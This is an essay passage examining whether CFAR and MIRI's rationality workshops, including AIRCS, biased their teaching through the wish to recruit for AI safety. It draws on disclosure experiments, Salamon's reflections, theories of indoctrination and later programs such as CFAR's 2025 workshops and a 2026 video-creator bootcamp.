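The best-known experiment on the subject is even less encouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer received advice from someone who had studied the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the volunteers whose advisers earned more for high estimates knew about this incentive.

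Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who profited from high estimates suggested about $20 when the volunteers did not know this, and about $24 when they did. The volunteers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who did not know. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, and that a warning may make advisers feel free to give biased advice.

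Later research complicates the commenter's point about trust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict, or when people could choose in private or change their minds later. But in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could avoid a conflict, having to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. A disclosure requirement could likewise lead an instructor to turn down a recruiting bonus, but the instructor can't easily stop believing that AI might kill everyone.

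These experiments mostly involve strangers and small sums, so the results may not carry over fully to teachers with sincere beliefs. The experiments also test whether disclosure protects people from biased advice, while the bait-and-switch charge is about whether people knew what they were choosing. An applicant who reads that the organizers hope to recruit for AI safety can decide not to come, even if the disclosure doesn't make the teaching less biased.

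For that purpose, timing matters a lot. If an instructor first mentions her hopes late at night in a shared house, the participant has already paid and traveled, and has to answer her in person. If the application page mentions them, the same person can read about them at home and decline without offending anyone. CFAR's refund policy also helps, because participants can ask for their money back if they think the workshop was not worth it two weeks after returning home. They can make that decision privately, although some may already have changed their career plans by then.

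## Does the wish to recruit distort the teaching?

Salamon concluded in 2022 that her wish to get people working on AI safety had made some of CFAR's teaching worse. Being honest with applicants about that wish would not have prevented this. It would have helped them decide whether to come, but they couldn't have told from an application page whether the instructors had chosen good exercises, or whether students who disagreed would feel free to say so.

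### Choosing what to teach

The lawyer who had attended a 2011 minicamp was among the critics of CFAR's December 2016 announcement. If CFAR officially held that AI risk mattered most, and its staff worked and socialized mainly with people who agreed, the lawyer predicted, they would feel "an enormous temptation" to discover and promote only the methods of reasoning that supported this view. Students would then learn the techniques that were best for making people care about AI risk, which might not be the best ones for reasoning.

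He thought this could happen even to honest teachers. People who prioritize AI risk may also think alike in other ways, so a staff made up of them could miss techniques that someone who thinks differently would have found. They couldn't use results to correct themselves, because nobody can measure whether AI risk has gone down. He also asked how many of the best experts would still be able to accuse CFAR of failure if it had trained them all in its methods.

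Suppose instructors try 40 exercises. Ten improve reasoning and also make people more concerned about AI, ten only improve reasoning, ten only raise concern, and ten do neither. Instructors who keep whatever raises concern end up with 20 exercises, half of which don't improve reasoning, and discard ten that do. More careful instructors might keep only the exercises that do both. An expert who inspected those ten one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each improves reasoning. But the course as a whole would push students toward concern about AI, because the instructors had discarded the ten exercises that improve reasoning without raising concern.

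A commenter on the announcement suggested a thought experiment that could reveal this kind of narrowing. Two copies of CFAR start with the same team, one devoted to reasoning in general and the other to AI safety. After two years apart, each writes a curriculum for the other. If the general organization's course for AI safety researchers were better than the specialists' own, specializing would have hurt even the specialists' own purpose.

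Salamon's later account matches much of the lawyer's prediction. In *Comment reply*, she wrote that she had thought gaps in people's general reasoning made it hard for them to take AI risk seriously, so she meant to improve their reasoning without persuading them of anything. But she rarely learned whether a technique had helped someone do better research. She had plenty of information about whether it moved people toward careers in AI safety or made them more likely to defer to MIRI, and this often determined which techniques she liked and taught.

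Her main example is internal double crux, a dialogue between a person's abstract beliefs and their gut feelings. It began as an honest attempt to improve reasoning, which she partly modeled on how mathematicians read a textbook, accepting a proof but questioning themselves until they see why the theorem has to be true. She then led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real. She gave the technique a prominent place in AIRCS and the MIRI Summer Fellows program, in large part because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. In hindsight, she guesses that people often used verbal arguments to overpower less verbal misgivings, even when the misgivings were right.

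This example covers only one technique and relies on Salamon's reconstruction of her own motives. Both programs were also openly about AI, so it doesn't show that the same thing happened at ordinary workshops. But in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she described several of the ordinary lessons as practice in the "core moves that alignment thinking needed". One was goal factoring, which Valentine Smith had used on his grading. Goal factoring was useful for grading regardless of why CFAR taught it, but the staff were developing the general curriculum with the difficulty of thinking about AI in mind.

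Caring about AI safety sometimes helped CFAR choose better methods. CFAR came to value Focusing, psychologist Eugene Gendlin's technique for putting a vague felt sense of a problem into words, partly because it had helped with concrete research. The staff could judge Focusing by the work it produced, whereas they judged internal double crux partly by whom it persuaded.

Some lessons may also weaken a student's defenses against bad arguments. People have habits that protect them from strange claims, such as saying "I don't know" when they have little evidence, or avoiding ideas and organizations they find distasteful. These habits get in the way of thinking about AI risk, so an instructor who wants students to consider it has a reason to loosen them. Salamon called this "disabling pieces of the epistemic immune system" and warned that students could become worse at detecting other false claims.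 She also thought that when CFAR encouraged people to make their goals more consistent, it sometimes removed whatever stopped them from suddenly treating a single goal as the purpose of all the others.

### Pressure to agree

Cotton-Barratt had mixed feelings about CFAR's new focus. He worried that it would increase the pressure on people to accept the community's view that AI safety was important instead of thinking it through for themselves. This concerned him because he agreed with Salamon that AI safety needed better thinking. A program meant to improve people's thinking would fail by her standard if it mainly produced agreement.

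Social pressure can change people's answers without any argument. Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which participants judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about 37% of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person in the room answered correctly. They could check the answer by looking at the lines. A student who hears a dozen instructors agree about AI has no such check, and some trust in the instructors' judgment is reasonable, so it is harder for the student to notice when they are agreeing because of pressure.

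Instructors may not notice that their wish to recruit is distorting their teaching. Some months into a job as a math tutor, Salamon realized that she had unconsciously been cueing her students to act as if her words made sense. She felt rewarded when they looked less confused, but she had lost the evidence that she needed to explain something again. An instructor who enjoys seeing people become convinced of AI risk could easily make the same mistake.

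The pressure to agree is stronger when disagreeing might lose someone a job. AIRCS staff were assessing participants' cultural fit as well as their ability, so someone who thought MIRI was wrong about AI had a reason to keep quiet, even if the staff would have welcomed the argument. By the Valve employee's account, many participants at the 2011 minicamp doubted existential risks, so a sceptic there would have had allies like the one in Asch's experiment.

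*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), written by a member of the rationalist community, draws on interviews with ten people associated with groups such as Leverage Research, a research organization whose work on psychology drifted into the occult. Brennan observes that nonsense can come to seem like common sense to someone who is introduced to four believers and kept away from critics. Some groups did this deliberately, while at Leverage it happened largely by accident, because people lived, worked and socialized together. Workshop guests also live, work and socialize together, but they go home in less than a week, which is an important protection. It protects them less if they then move to the Bay Area and make most of their friends among the alumni.

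### What Salamon calls narrative syncing

Some of this pressure comes through ordinary statements. In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Salamon distinguished sentences that share information from sentences that coordinate a group. "It will probably rain tomorrow" is a prediction, and saying it doesn't affect the weather. "The sand is lava; if you touch it you die" sets the rules of a game. She called a sentence "narrative syncing" if its main purpose is to agree with others on "how we all think or talk about a given thing around here".

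This is often useful. When the founder of a colloquium announces that it meets at three on Wednesdays, everyone understands that the announcement sets the time. Such a sentence causes trouble when it seems to report a fact instead.

Salamon's example is "Alec", a composite of several AIRCS participants, who asks what career he should choose to help with AI risk. In one version, she says she isn't sure and mentions some groups that are hiring, but says she knows of no ready-made career with a reasonable guarantee of helping. Alec is frustrated and wonders why he signed up. In another version, she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and then apply to AI safety organizations. Alec is satisfied, but she feels "vaguely dirty" and doesn't know why.

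She later decided that Alec had been asking which careers would make her, MIRI and effective altruists regard him as a real member of the group. In her second answer she told him this, but it sounded like a judgment about what would reduce AI risk. If she had the conversation again, she would tell him that the group tries not to have an official answer, then give her own views and warn him that others disagree and that she might change her mind. She admits that even this is partly narrative syncing, because "we think for ourselves here" is also a statement about how the group is supposed to behave, and it may be false.

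Salamon describes two harms. A listener may treat a social signal as evidence and change their beliefs. Other people may stop saying what they think, since disagreeing with the statement now looks like disagreeing with the group. Her large example is whether advancing machine learning is harmful, and her small one is whether someone chose good groceries for the workshop. If people can't criticize the groceries, they will probably hesitate to criticize the group's views on AI.

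A commenter thought the confusion was uncommon and not very interesting. Someone who asks a go club's members how to get stronger at the game will hear much the same advice whether they want to win or to fit in, and following it will help with both. The example works because go players find out when their advice is bad. In AI safety, a person can follow the group's advice for ten years, gain its respect and never learn whether the work reduced the risk. A camp could check whether "AI safety is the most important problem" is meant as information by asking whether a student who bet against it would be any less welcome afterwards.

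### Deference to instructors

Alec also wanted someone he admired to make the decision for him. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, examines this kind of deference in *Dangers of deference* (2022). He accepts that people often have to defer, because others know more than they do about most things. But someone who adopts an opinion without the reasoning behind it can't apply it well to a new situation or revise it correctly when the evidence changes. People who expect to defer also have less reason to look for evidence themselves.

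People who defer to one another can count the same evidence several times, even if everyone is sincere. Suppose a student gives a claim about AI a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. An instructor endorses it, and the student correctly judges this endorsement to be three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. Four more instructors then endorse the claim, but they are only repeating the first, so the student should stay at 25%. A student who mistakes them for independent judges will multiply the odds by three four more times and reach 243 to 9, or about 96%.

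Benson-Tilsen adds that people may copy beliefs their leaders don't hold, because they guess what a leader thinks from actions that are sometimes for show. AIRCS participants could have made a related mistake. MIRI kept some of its research private, so Salamon tried to make the workshops impressive and display the staff's thinking skill, hoping this would help participants judge whether MIRI might be good at the research they couldn't see. She later counted this among the ways her concern about AI had led her to rely on social manipulation.

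Benson-Tilsen found CFAR's earlier programs "often very helpful", including to himself, but also "not infrequently damaging" to how people formed beliefs. He thought CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, did not do nearly enough to treat newcomers as authors of the group's story. He compared the problem to a hydra because fixing one instance left the underlying cause in place.

Telling students to defer less is easier than showing them how. A contributor to *Yudkowsky, being the best strategic thinker on the topic of existential risk* points out that becoming an expert in just one of the field's difficult questions would take at least a career, so a beginner can't work out all of them alone. Yet the same contributor had told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* defended delegating one's beliefs to mainstream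 thinkers, but not to contrarians. Participants who followed that rule in CFAR's early years would have given little weight to their instructors' unusual views about AI.

Another commenter suggested deferring to others about what is worth investigating. When someone trustworthy holds a surprising view, one can study what they studied and still reach one's own conclusion. This would suit a student at a camp well, since an instructor's fear of AI is a good reason to read about the subject but not to give up physics.

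According to Brennan, people who pride themselves on independent thought may defer so much because they have decided that society is wrong, know they can't do better alone, and so look for someone who is more right. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the troubled groups, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". A course that spends its first day on the mistakes of experts could therefore leave students more dependent on its teacher.

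### Urgency

A teacher who believes that time is short may see little point in letting students take years to make up their minds. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Salamon examined the idea of AI risk as an emergency after people told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of it. She argued that the right response depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Skipping a night's sleep may help with a problem that has to be solved in five hours, but not with one that will take a year.

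It also depends on how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Salamon thought that nobody had such a clear plan for AI risk, and that the most dangerous period could come within a couple of years or after more than thirty. She therefore recommended a fairly normal life in which people build broad abilities, such as scientific knowledge and experience of finishing projects, and keep up their hobbies and friendships. Her argument rests more on the lack of a good plan than on the timing, so most of it still holds if AI advances faster than she expected.

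By this reasoning, a camp that teaches teenagers topology for its own sake may help AI safety more than one that hurries them toward the field, because they may need abilities that nobody can yet name. Salamon worried about people who had enjoyed mathematics and history but came to feel that anything not labeled as relevant to AI risk was a waste.

Urgency can also make people impatient with objections. In the 2016 dispute, a defender of CFAR's new focus told the lawyer that he might sympathize more with the staff if he felt more urgency. The defender wrote that AI risk was important enough to work on "even though there are no obvious feedback loops". That may justify working on AI risk, but it doesn't answer the lawyer's worry about the teaching. If the stakes are so high, it is even more important that CFAR be able to find out if its methods are wrong.

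By 2020, Salamon had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were starting to take radical AI scenarios seriously. She had seen some of them lose their sense of what they were allowed to enjoy and agonize over whether to buy a hot cocoa. Two years later, she described effective altruists burning themselves out on machine learning internships, a sacrifice that made no sense to her. The people she described had come to her to talk, so her account can't show how common such reactions are.

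Two people who replied to *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* recognized themselves in it. Ben Pace recalled a period at university when he would start meetings by listing 10 to 15 possible topics and working out which were most useful. He regarded such difficulties as transitional and credited the ideas of CFAR and LessWrong with greatly improving his life. Kaj Sotala had experienced most of the disruptions Salamon described, but he traced them to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. Those feelings had led him to the same reasoning when friends were suicidal. He suspected that people with such feelings are also the most drawn to rationalist ideas. If so, organizers who recruit by stressing the emergency will tend to attract the people this can hurt most.

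### Is it indoctrination?

Philosophers of education have defined indoctrination by the teacher's intention, the method, the content, or the effect on the student.

In *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), Ivan Snook defined indoctrination as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. He counted results the teacher foresees as intended, as well as those the teacher wants. An instructor who hopes that students will weigh the evidence and then worry about AI is not indoctrinating them in this sense. But an instructor who uses an exercise knowing that it convinces people whether or not they have good reasons probably is.

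Indoctrination can be defined by method, that is, by how the student came to hold the belief. Michael Hand, in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), treats it as getting people to believe something by means other than relevant evidence and argument. Admiration for an instructor and fear of losing new friends would both count as such means, even if the belief is true.

Others, including Antony Flew, have reserved the word "indoctrination" for teaching doctrines, which are roughly beliefs that teachers present as known truths when they are not. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), Hand defends a related rule that teachers should leave a question open if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. The size of the danger from AI seems to be such a question, since the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project understood each other's case and still disagreed.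 Hand requires more than disagreement, since people also disagree about whether vaccines work, but neither group seemed to be ignoring the evidence.

Harvey Siegel, in *Educating Reason* (1988), was most concerned with how students end up holding their beliefs, and objected to teaching that leaves them unable or unwilling to respond to evidence. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena's *Indoctrination* (2009) similarly focuses on closed-mindedness, in which a person is too emotionally attached to a belief to give due weight to reasons against it. A sincere teacher can cause this without meaning to.

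The table applies the four criteria to a calibration class, an AI risk class in which students hear one view, and the same AI risk class with able critics present.

| Criterion | Calibration class | AI risk, one view | AI risk, critics present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention: belief regardless of evidence | No, the aim is accuracy | Only if the instructor wants or foresees it | Unlikely, unless the critics are there for show |
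| Method: means other than evidence and argument | No, students check their own answers | Partly, if trust in the instructor fills the gaps | Less, though friends and status still matter |
| Content: an open question taught as settled | No, the scoring rule has a proof | Yes, if the instructor presents the danger as settled | No, students can see that it is open |
| Outcome: closed-minded belief | Unlikely | Possible | Less likely, but still possible |

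A class that presents one view is therefore not necessarily indoctrination. An instructor can explain their reasons, admit that others disagree, and send students to read the critics. But students who hear only one side have to rely on the instructor's fairness, and most of the worrying answers in the table are in that column.

The calibration class does best under all four criteria, though its teacher can bias it through the choice of questions. If every practice question came from AI benchmarks on which forecasters had underestimated progress, students would learn to expect fast progress. If the questions were about the price of green hydrogen, where forecasters had been too optimistic, they would learn to expect slow progress. Each answer would be correct, so a student could score very well and still leave with a skewed view of technology. Mixing the subjects mostly solves this.

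Inviting a critic may help a lot for the time it takes, since a single ally made such a difference in Asch's experiment. But the critic has to be good, and has to stay long enough for students to argue with them over dinner. A month later, an organizer could ask students to give the best argument against their own view and say what would change their minds. A student who answers both questions well has probably learned to reason about the danger, even if they put it at 25%. A low estimate such as 1% isn't enough to show this, because a student who can't answer either question may have picked it up from a different crowd.

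### Should students practice on AI risk at all?

A camp could avoid most of these difficulties by leaving AI out. The case for including it goes back to Yudkowsky's *Something to Protect* (2008), where he argued that people develop real skill in reasoning for the sake of something they care about more than being rational. Students who practice only on trivia have little to lose by being wrong, and may never learn how they reason when an answer is frightening or means changing their plans. Salamon had similarly hoped that fear of AI would make CFAR's staff insist on techniques that worked.

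A commenter on *Comment reply* suggested that this idea conflicts with another Yudkowsky essay, *Politics Is the Mind-Killer* (2007), which warns that people reason badly when their side is at stake. The commenter agreed that it is important to reason well about political questions, but thought them a very poor place to learn how. They called AI safety "hard-mode", especially if nearly all the guides had accepted one view and only wanted to "help" students reach it.

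Salamon answered that anyone who wants to do something real and difficult in a group, such as AI safety, has to understand how groups prevent people from reasoning. She thought CFAR had wrongly treated rationality as mainly an individual skill for most of its history, when resisting group pressure was a large part of it. Some of her colleagues had said so at times, but she hadn't known what to do about it.

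The two positions are compatible if subjects are taught in the right order. Medical students learn to read X-rays from cases with known diagnoses before they face a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. A camp could likewise begin with questions that have known answers, move on to disputes in which the staff have no stake, and take up AI only when students can catch their teachers' mistakes. Ten days may be too short for that, but it would still be odd to start with AI, since it is the subject on which the instructors most want to be believed.

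Brennan's interviews support practicing on problems with an outside check. The groups that went wrong tended to spend their time on very long conversations about psychology and their own members, while groups that wrote software or built things tended to stay healthy. Brennan treats CFAR as an apparent exception, because it worked on the mind without going wrong as Leverage did. Brennan thinks this is partly because CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and kept the ones that seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. Salamon blames a similar way of choosing techniques for CFAR's lack of progress. Both may be right, since brief tests on outsiders can keep a technique from taking over anyone's life but don't show whether it makes people more accurate about AI.

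Some participants also came away unconvinced, which is evidence that the teaching did not overwhelm everyone. The lawyer still called AI risk "a very important cause" five years after his minicamp, but he worked on homelessness and donated to experiments with a universal income. The sceptic who attended in May 2016 enjoyed the workshop but still doubted much of MIRI's work. These cases do not show that the teaching was balanced, just as converts do not show that it was slanted, because either kind of course will persuade some people and leave others unconvinced.

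Salamon suspected that a number of participants had suffered "subtle damage" to their skills, outlook or taste that was hard for them or the staff to notice. In 2025 she denied that the staff had neglected their duty to individual participants and attributed the harm to fairly common group habits, which also affect how individuals think when they go along with a group.

If indoctrination is judged by its outcome, it doesn't matter much whether a bad habit belonged to one instructor or to the whole group, because the student ends up just as closed-minded. Salamon thought the workshops had probably been good for people on balance, particularly for those who attended briefly and kept other influences in their lives. If she is right, the people most exposed to the harm are those who stayed and joined the community, including many of the recruits whose independent judgment was supposed to help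 AI safety.

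## Can one program both teach reasoning and recruit for AI safety?

From 2018 to 2020, MIRI and CFAR held workshops that were openly about AI risk and served partly to recruit staff for MIRI. Owen Cotton-Barratt had already proposed that separate organizations do the teaching and the AI safety work. CFAR has since returned to teaching without the AI mission, and in July 2026 MIRI helped pay for a program with no reasoning course.

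| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open recruitment with reasoning lessons | Participants know the purpose | People who want a job have a reason to hide their doubts |
| Separate organizations | The teachers have no recruits to find | Someone has to pay for the neutral organization |
| Reasoning lessons without the mission | Guests matter whether or not they can help AI safety | Uncertain income and little evidence of results |
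| Open persuasion without a reasoning course | Nobody expects neutral training | Pressure from mentors, and viewers who may not know who paid |

### Recruiting in the open

The workshops were called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). A CFAR staff member counted about nine a year from February 2018, with roughly 15 participants each. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four-day workshops in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California, that alternated lessons similar to CFAR's with sessions on forecasting and the technical problems of AI safety. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. It sought participants from communities whose thinking styles it considered well suited to the subject, such as functional programmers, who write software in a mathematical style.

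CFAR had tried a milder mixture in September 2016, when it added a day of discussion about AI to an ordinary workshop.

An AIRCS staff member recalled that the website stated the recruiting purpose. A version of MIRI's page from 2023 or later invites people who are enthusiastic about thinking about AI risk and does not mention jobs, so the statement may have been in an earlier version. The staff member also believed that all or most participants had a technical interview before MIRI invited them, which would have been a strong hint that the program was recruiting.

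About a fourth of the AIRCS program was circling, a group exercise in which people talk about what they feel and notice. If one person says they feel tense, another might ask what set it off, and the group stays with that instead of changing the subject. Circling can bring strangers close quickly, and some of the people there were deciding whom MIRI should hire. The staff member thought the team had handled the tension between supporting participants and judging them well, and had wronged nobody. By this account, most participants had a good experience, and those who didn't mostly felt they had wasted their time.

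In *AIRCS Workshop* (2020), a rejected applicant named Arthur described the same tension as he experienced it. He was a former postdoctoral researcher from France who wanted an internship at MIRI and needed the salary. In his first interview, he said he wasn't convinced that MIRI's work was important, and that because MIRI raises money by convincing people, it has an incentive to be persuasive whether or not it is right. MIRI invited him to a workshop anyway and paid him well for a two-day programming test.

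Instructors asked the participants to practice CFAR's techniques on an AI problem or a personal one. One of Arthur's biggest personal problems was that he had no job, and the instructor helping him with it might also have a say in whether he got one. During the circles he felt he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who were considering him for an internship. On the last day, before he knew the result, he filled in a feedback form on what had been part of his job interview.

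Arthur did hold back some of his disagreement. Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI recruiter, gave a talk that compared the computing power of brains and machines, then asked what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought the argument made no sense, because fast hardware does nothing until someone has worked out a program to run on it. He gave a narrower objection instead, partly because the full one was hard to put into words and partly because it "probably would not have helped my recruitment".

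Arthur also asked several staff members why they put the chance of AI destroying all life within a century at 2% or more. Their answers didn't convince him, and one told him his questions meant he didn't really understand the risks. If staff treat doubt as a lack of understanding, and want to hire people who understand, they will tend to hire people who agree with them. Shlegeris thought Arthur had misinterpreted several of the remarks he reported, but didn't single out this one.

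MIRI turned Arthur down half a week after the workshop. Replying to his account, Shlegeris agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. He said he tried to be as open with applicants as he could and thought he had warned them about it. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit right away, and the workshop confirmed it. Arthur answered that he would have liked to hear that guess earlier. Salamon added that hiring for MIRI was only one of the aims. Some participants went on to AI safety research elsewhere and some learned that the field didn't suit them, and she counted both as good outcomes.

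Arthur warned readers that the rejection had probably affected his account, and he admitted that he had misremembered some of what people said. He was glad he had gone and thought the staff cared about the participants. Another commenter suspected that the hiring question had bothered Arthur more than it bothers most people at such events. But someone who had attended the 2016 experiment wrote that they too had left confused.

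Arthur knew that MIRI was judging him, so the bait-and-switch charge doesn't apply to him, but that knowledge also made him careful. MIRI could have reduced the problem by keeping the people who helped participants out of the hiring decision. Similarly, the American Psychological Association's ethics code says that when a training program requires students to have therapy, the teachers who grade them may not be their therapists. Under such a rule, MIRI's recruiter would have learned less about each applicant, but what he learned from people trying to please him was not very reliable.

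### Two organizations

Cotton-Barratt proposed a larger separation in a comment on CFAR's December 2016 announcement. A new organization would work on reasoning for AI safety, and CFAR would continue teaching general rationality. His model was GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public based on evidence. When its staff wanted to explore riskier kinds of giving, they built Open Philanthropy as a separate organization and left GiveWell's work unchanged.

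He thought that a general rationality program needs teachers whose real goal is better reasoning, and a public that believes this. He expected CFAR to have such teachers, but thought the public would be harder to convince if the organization had an AI safety mission, however sincere its teachers were. He also thought the general organization should keep CFAR's name, because the name was more valuable there.

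Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff to run a good stand-alone rationality organization in CFAR's place. Cotton-Barratt granted that this might be a close question in 2016 but did not expect it to stay close for more than a few years. He worried about the downsides of a split and about losing the benefits of working together, and noted that splitting might be easier early than late. Salamon mentioned Convergence, a small neutral project that Julia Galef was about to start, which Cotton-Barratt found interesting but too specialized to remove most of his concern.

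GiveWell's history helps explain why money was such an obstacle. Open Philanthropy had the backing of a wealthy foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell could keep the donors who liked its recommendations. Most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI risk. After a split, many of those donors would probably have followed the AI safety organization. The neutral organization would have kept a well-known name but had to find new supporters.

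A formal split between organizations also achieves little if the same people work at both, as some did at CFAR and MIRI. An instructor at a neutral organization has to be able to lose interest in AI risk without losing a job or most of their friends.

### CFAR without the mission

Nine years later, CFAR became roughly the organization Cotton-Barratt had described. It kept its name and stopped trying to recruit for AI safety. Salamon wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* that CFAR no longer designs its plans around finding AI safety staff or persuading people to support better AI policy.

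The change took several steps. CFAR's pause after 2020 was not complete, because in 2022 it announced four workshops near Prague, which it later described as experimental. In June 2025 it taught a mini-workshop at Arbor Summer Camp. About half the material was new, and CFAR promised in its advertisement to treat participants more obviously as "fellow investigators". Two full pilot workshops followed, in California in November 2025 and in Texas in January 2026.

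About two-thirds of the new workshop is classic material such as trigger-action plans. The rest draws on a wider set of thinkers. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't collect all the knowledge in an economy because it is scattered among many people. CFAR uses this as a metaphor for the mind, where a deliberate plan can override habits and feelings that contain useful information. Other classes borrow from the architect Christopher Alexander, who studied how parts work together in a whole, and the physicist David Deutsch, who stresses testing ideas by looking for their errors.

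Salamon wants the workshops to feel like a convention of rationality hobbyists from many philosophical schools. Guests bring their own methods, and instructors try not to claim more authority than the guests have. Having several schools present makes any one opinion less likely to become mandatory, which should reduce what she had called narrative syncing. She also says she is no longer in "emergency mode" about AI risk, and hopes this will help her notice things about people that she used to miss.

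All of CFAR's instructors now work part-time. In earlier years, many staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon used to panic when a public discussion cast doubt on CFAR because she expected the staff to become discouraged. People with other work and other sources of meaning can more easily admit that a workshop is failing, or close it.

Salamon reports that the November pilot went well. Its best-liked activity was "Questing", which took three and a half hours on the fourth day. Participants took turns working on whatever they chose for about ten minutes while a partner helped as directed. Similar exercises in earlier years had left many people feeling hurried or attacked, but this one felt friendly. She based her account on exit surveys and her own impressions, and published it in a fundraising appeal less than two months later. The appeal was part of a series in which CFAR (2025)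 explained what it had changed its mind about.

Independent accounts of CFAR workshops are scarce. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (February 2026), a participant reported finding "surprisingly little information online" about what happens at one. CFAR was encouraged enough to plan another, which Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* in June 2026. It was scheduled for September 30 to October 4 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

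CFAR still has trouble finding out whether its techniques work. Salamon compared the workshops with Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert where people experiment with their identities but also have to repair complicated electronic art without spare parts. She thought the workshops had too few tasks like these repairs, where anyone can see whether the work has succeeded, and asked readers for ideas. The new mission also doesn't address Duncan Sabien's warning about how some of the staff had treated people.

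CFAR's funding is uncertain too. A workshop with 25 participants paying $2,000 to $5,000 each brings in $50,000 to $125,000 before any financial aid, and CFAR hopes this will roughly cover its costs. Many effective altruists used to accept the price because they believed the workshop would make them better at doing good. CFAR no longer makes that claim, and it has given up its main appeal to donors worried about AI. Salamon admits CFAR has no proven way to support itself. It could sell its house in Bodega Bay and operate on the proceeds for a few years, but if the new approach can't cover its costs, she plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

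Her own motives still "do and don't relate to AI safety". For example, she hopes that people who learn to trust their own judgment will be less inclined to help AI companies. This hope is a weak form of the indirect route. She has stated it publicly, and if her account is right, it no longer determines which guests the staff find interesting.

### A bootcamp for video creators

In July 2026 nearly 60 video creators moved into Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley that rationalists often use, for a month-long program called Plz Don't Kill Us. MIRI paid part of the cost, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* (2026). The fellows lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The video could be about anything, as long as it wasn't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Yudkowsky, other AI safety experts and internet celebrities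 visited.

The program's name was unlikely to make anyone think it was a neutral course, but the organizers tried hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to post about AI. Ronny Fernandez, who created the program with the writer Aella, said it was "really hard to run a fellowship that’s not an indoctrination camp", and that organizers who don't try hard enough will end up running one by accident. He didn't want fellows to act more frightened than they were to impress their mentors. Unlike Arthur, the fellows weren't being considered for jobs, but they spent a month in their mentors' community.

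The freedom was also strategic. The organizers thought that creators who stay themselves make better videos and win more trust, and they wanted good relations with any who became famous. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said keltan, an organizer who works for MIRI. So the bootcamp had its own indirect route, which relied on friendship and large audiences instead of better reasoning.

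Even if the fellows know about this plan, their viewers might not. Someone who follows a creator for her jokes may never learn that a program partly funded by MIRI housed her for a month. If the creator later asks her viewers to support a law on AI, some of them would want to know about the program, and she could tell them in one line of her profile.

A short video can tell people that AI may be dangerous, but it leaves little room for the reasons or the objections. The organizers' rule against misinformation helps keep false claims out, but it does not teach viewers to judge the next video they see, which may be better produced and argue the opposite view.

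### What can reasoning lessons still add?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he had turned to creating rationalists after years of slow progress. By late 2026, most American voters told pollsters that AI could plausibly threaten humanity, so teaching rationality in order to persuade people of the danger has lost much of its original justification. Videos can also persuade more people than workshops. A half-week residential workshop with 25 guests can win over at most 25 people, but a video with 100,000 viewers wins over 100 if it persuades one viewer in a thousand.

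A few unusual recruits may still matter more than many others. MIRI wanted exceptional programmers, and AIRCS gave it several days to get to know them. Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer who works with MIRI, went to eight or ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with people like himself. But an organization can also meet talented people at an openly advertised research workshop without teaching them to examine their feelings.

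The improvement version has a better case. Many people who now influence AI policy have only recently begun to think about it, and they can become worried without knowing what to do. A legislator may have to judge whether a pause in AI development could be enforced, or how far to trust a company's tests of its own product. Public debate exposes people to arguments on both sides, but it rarely makes them keep a record of how often they were right, as forecasting lessons do. These lessons last less than an hour and have better evidence behind them than a residential workshop, and a legislator's staff could take one without joining a community.

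How much teaching reasoning would help depends on what is holding AI safety back. If legislators already know what would reduce the risk but lack the votes, teaching their staff to reason better won't win those votes. In 2016, when AI safety had few supporters, Salamon argued that thinking was the bottleneck. Anyone who now wants to fund reasoning lessons to advance AI safety has to argue that thinking is still the bottleneck.

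### Rules for organizers

Organizers of university clubs, retreats and reading groups also teach people about AI risk and hope that some will join the field. In a post first drafted in December 2022, an EA Forum contributor described how these programs can go wrong. The organizers want people to start helping, so they have less reason to check whether their arguments are sound, and many are not experts in AI. Participants may skim the readings, defer to whoever leads the discussion, and leave with a conclusion they can't defend.

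The contributor's suggestions amount to a short set of rules:

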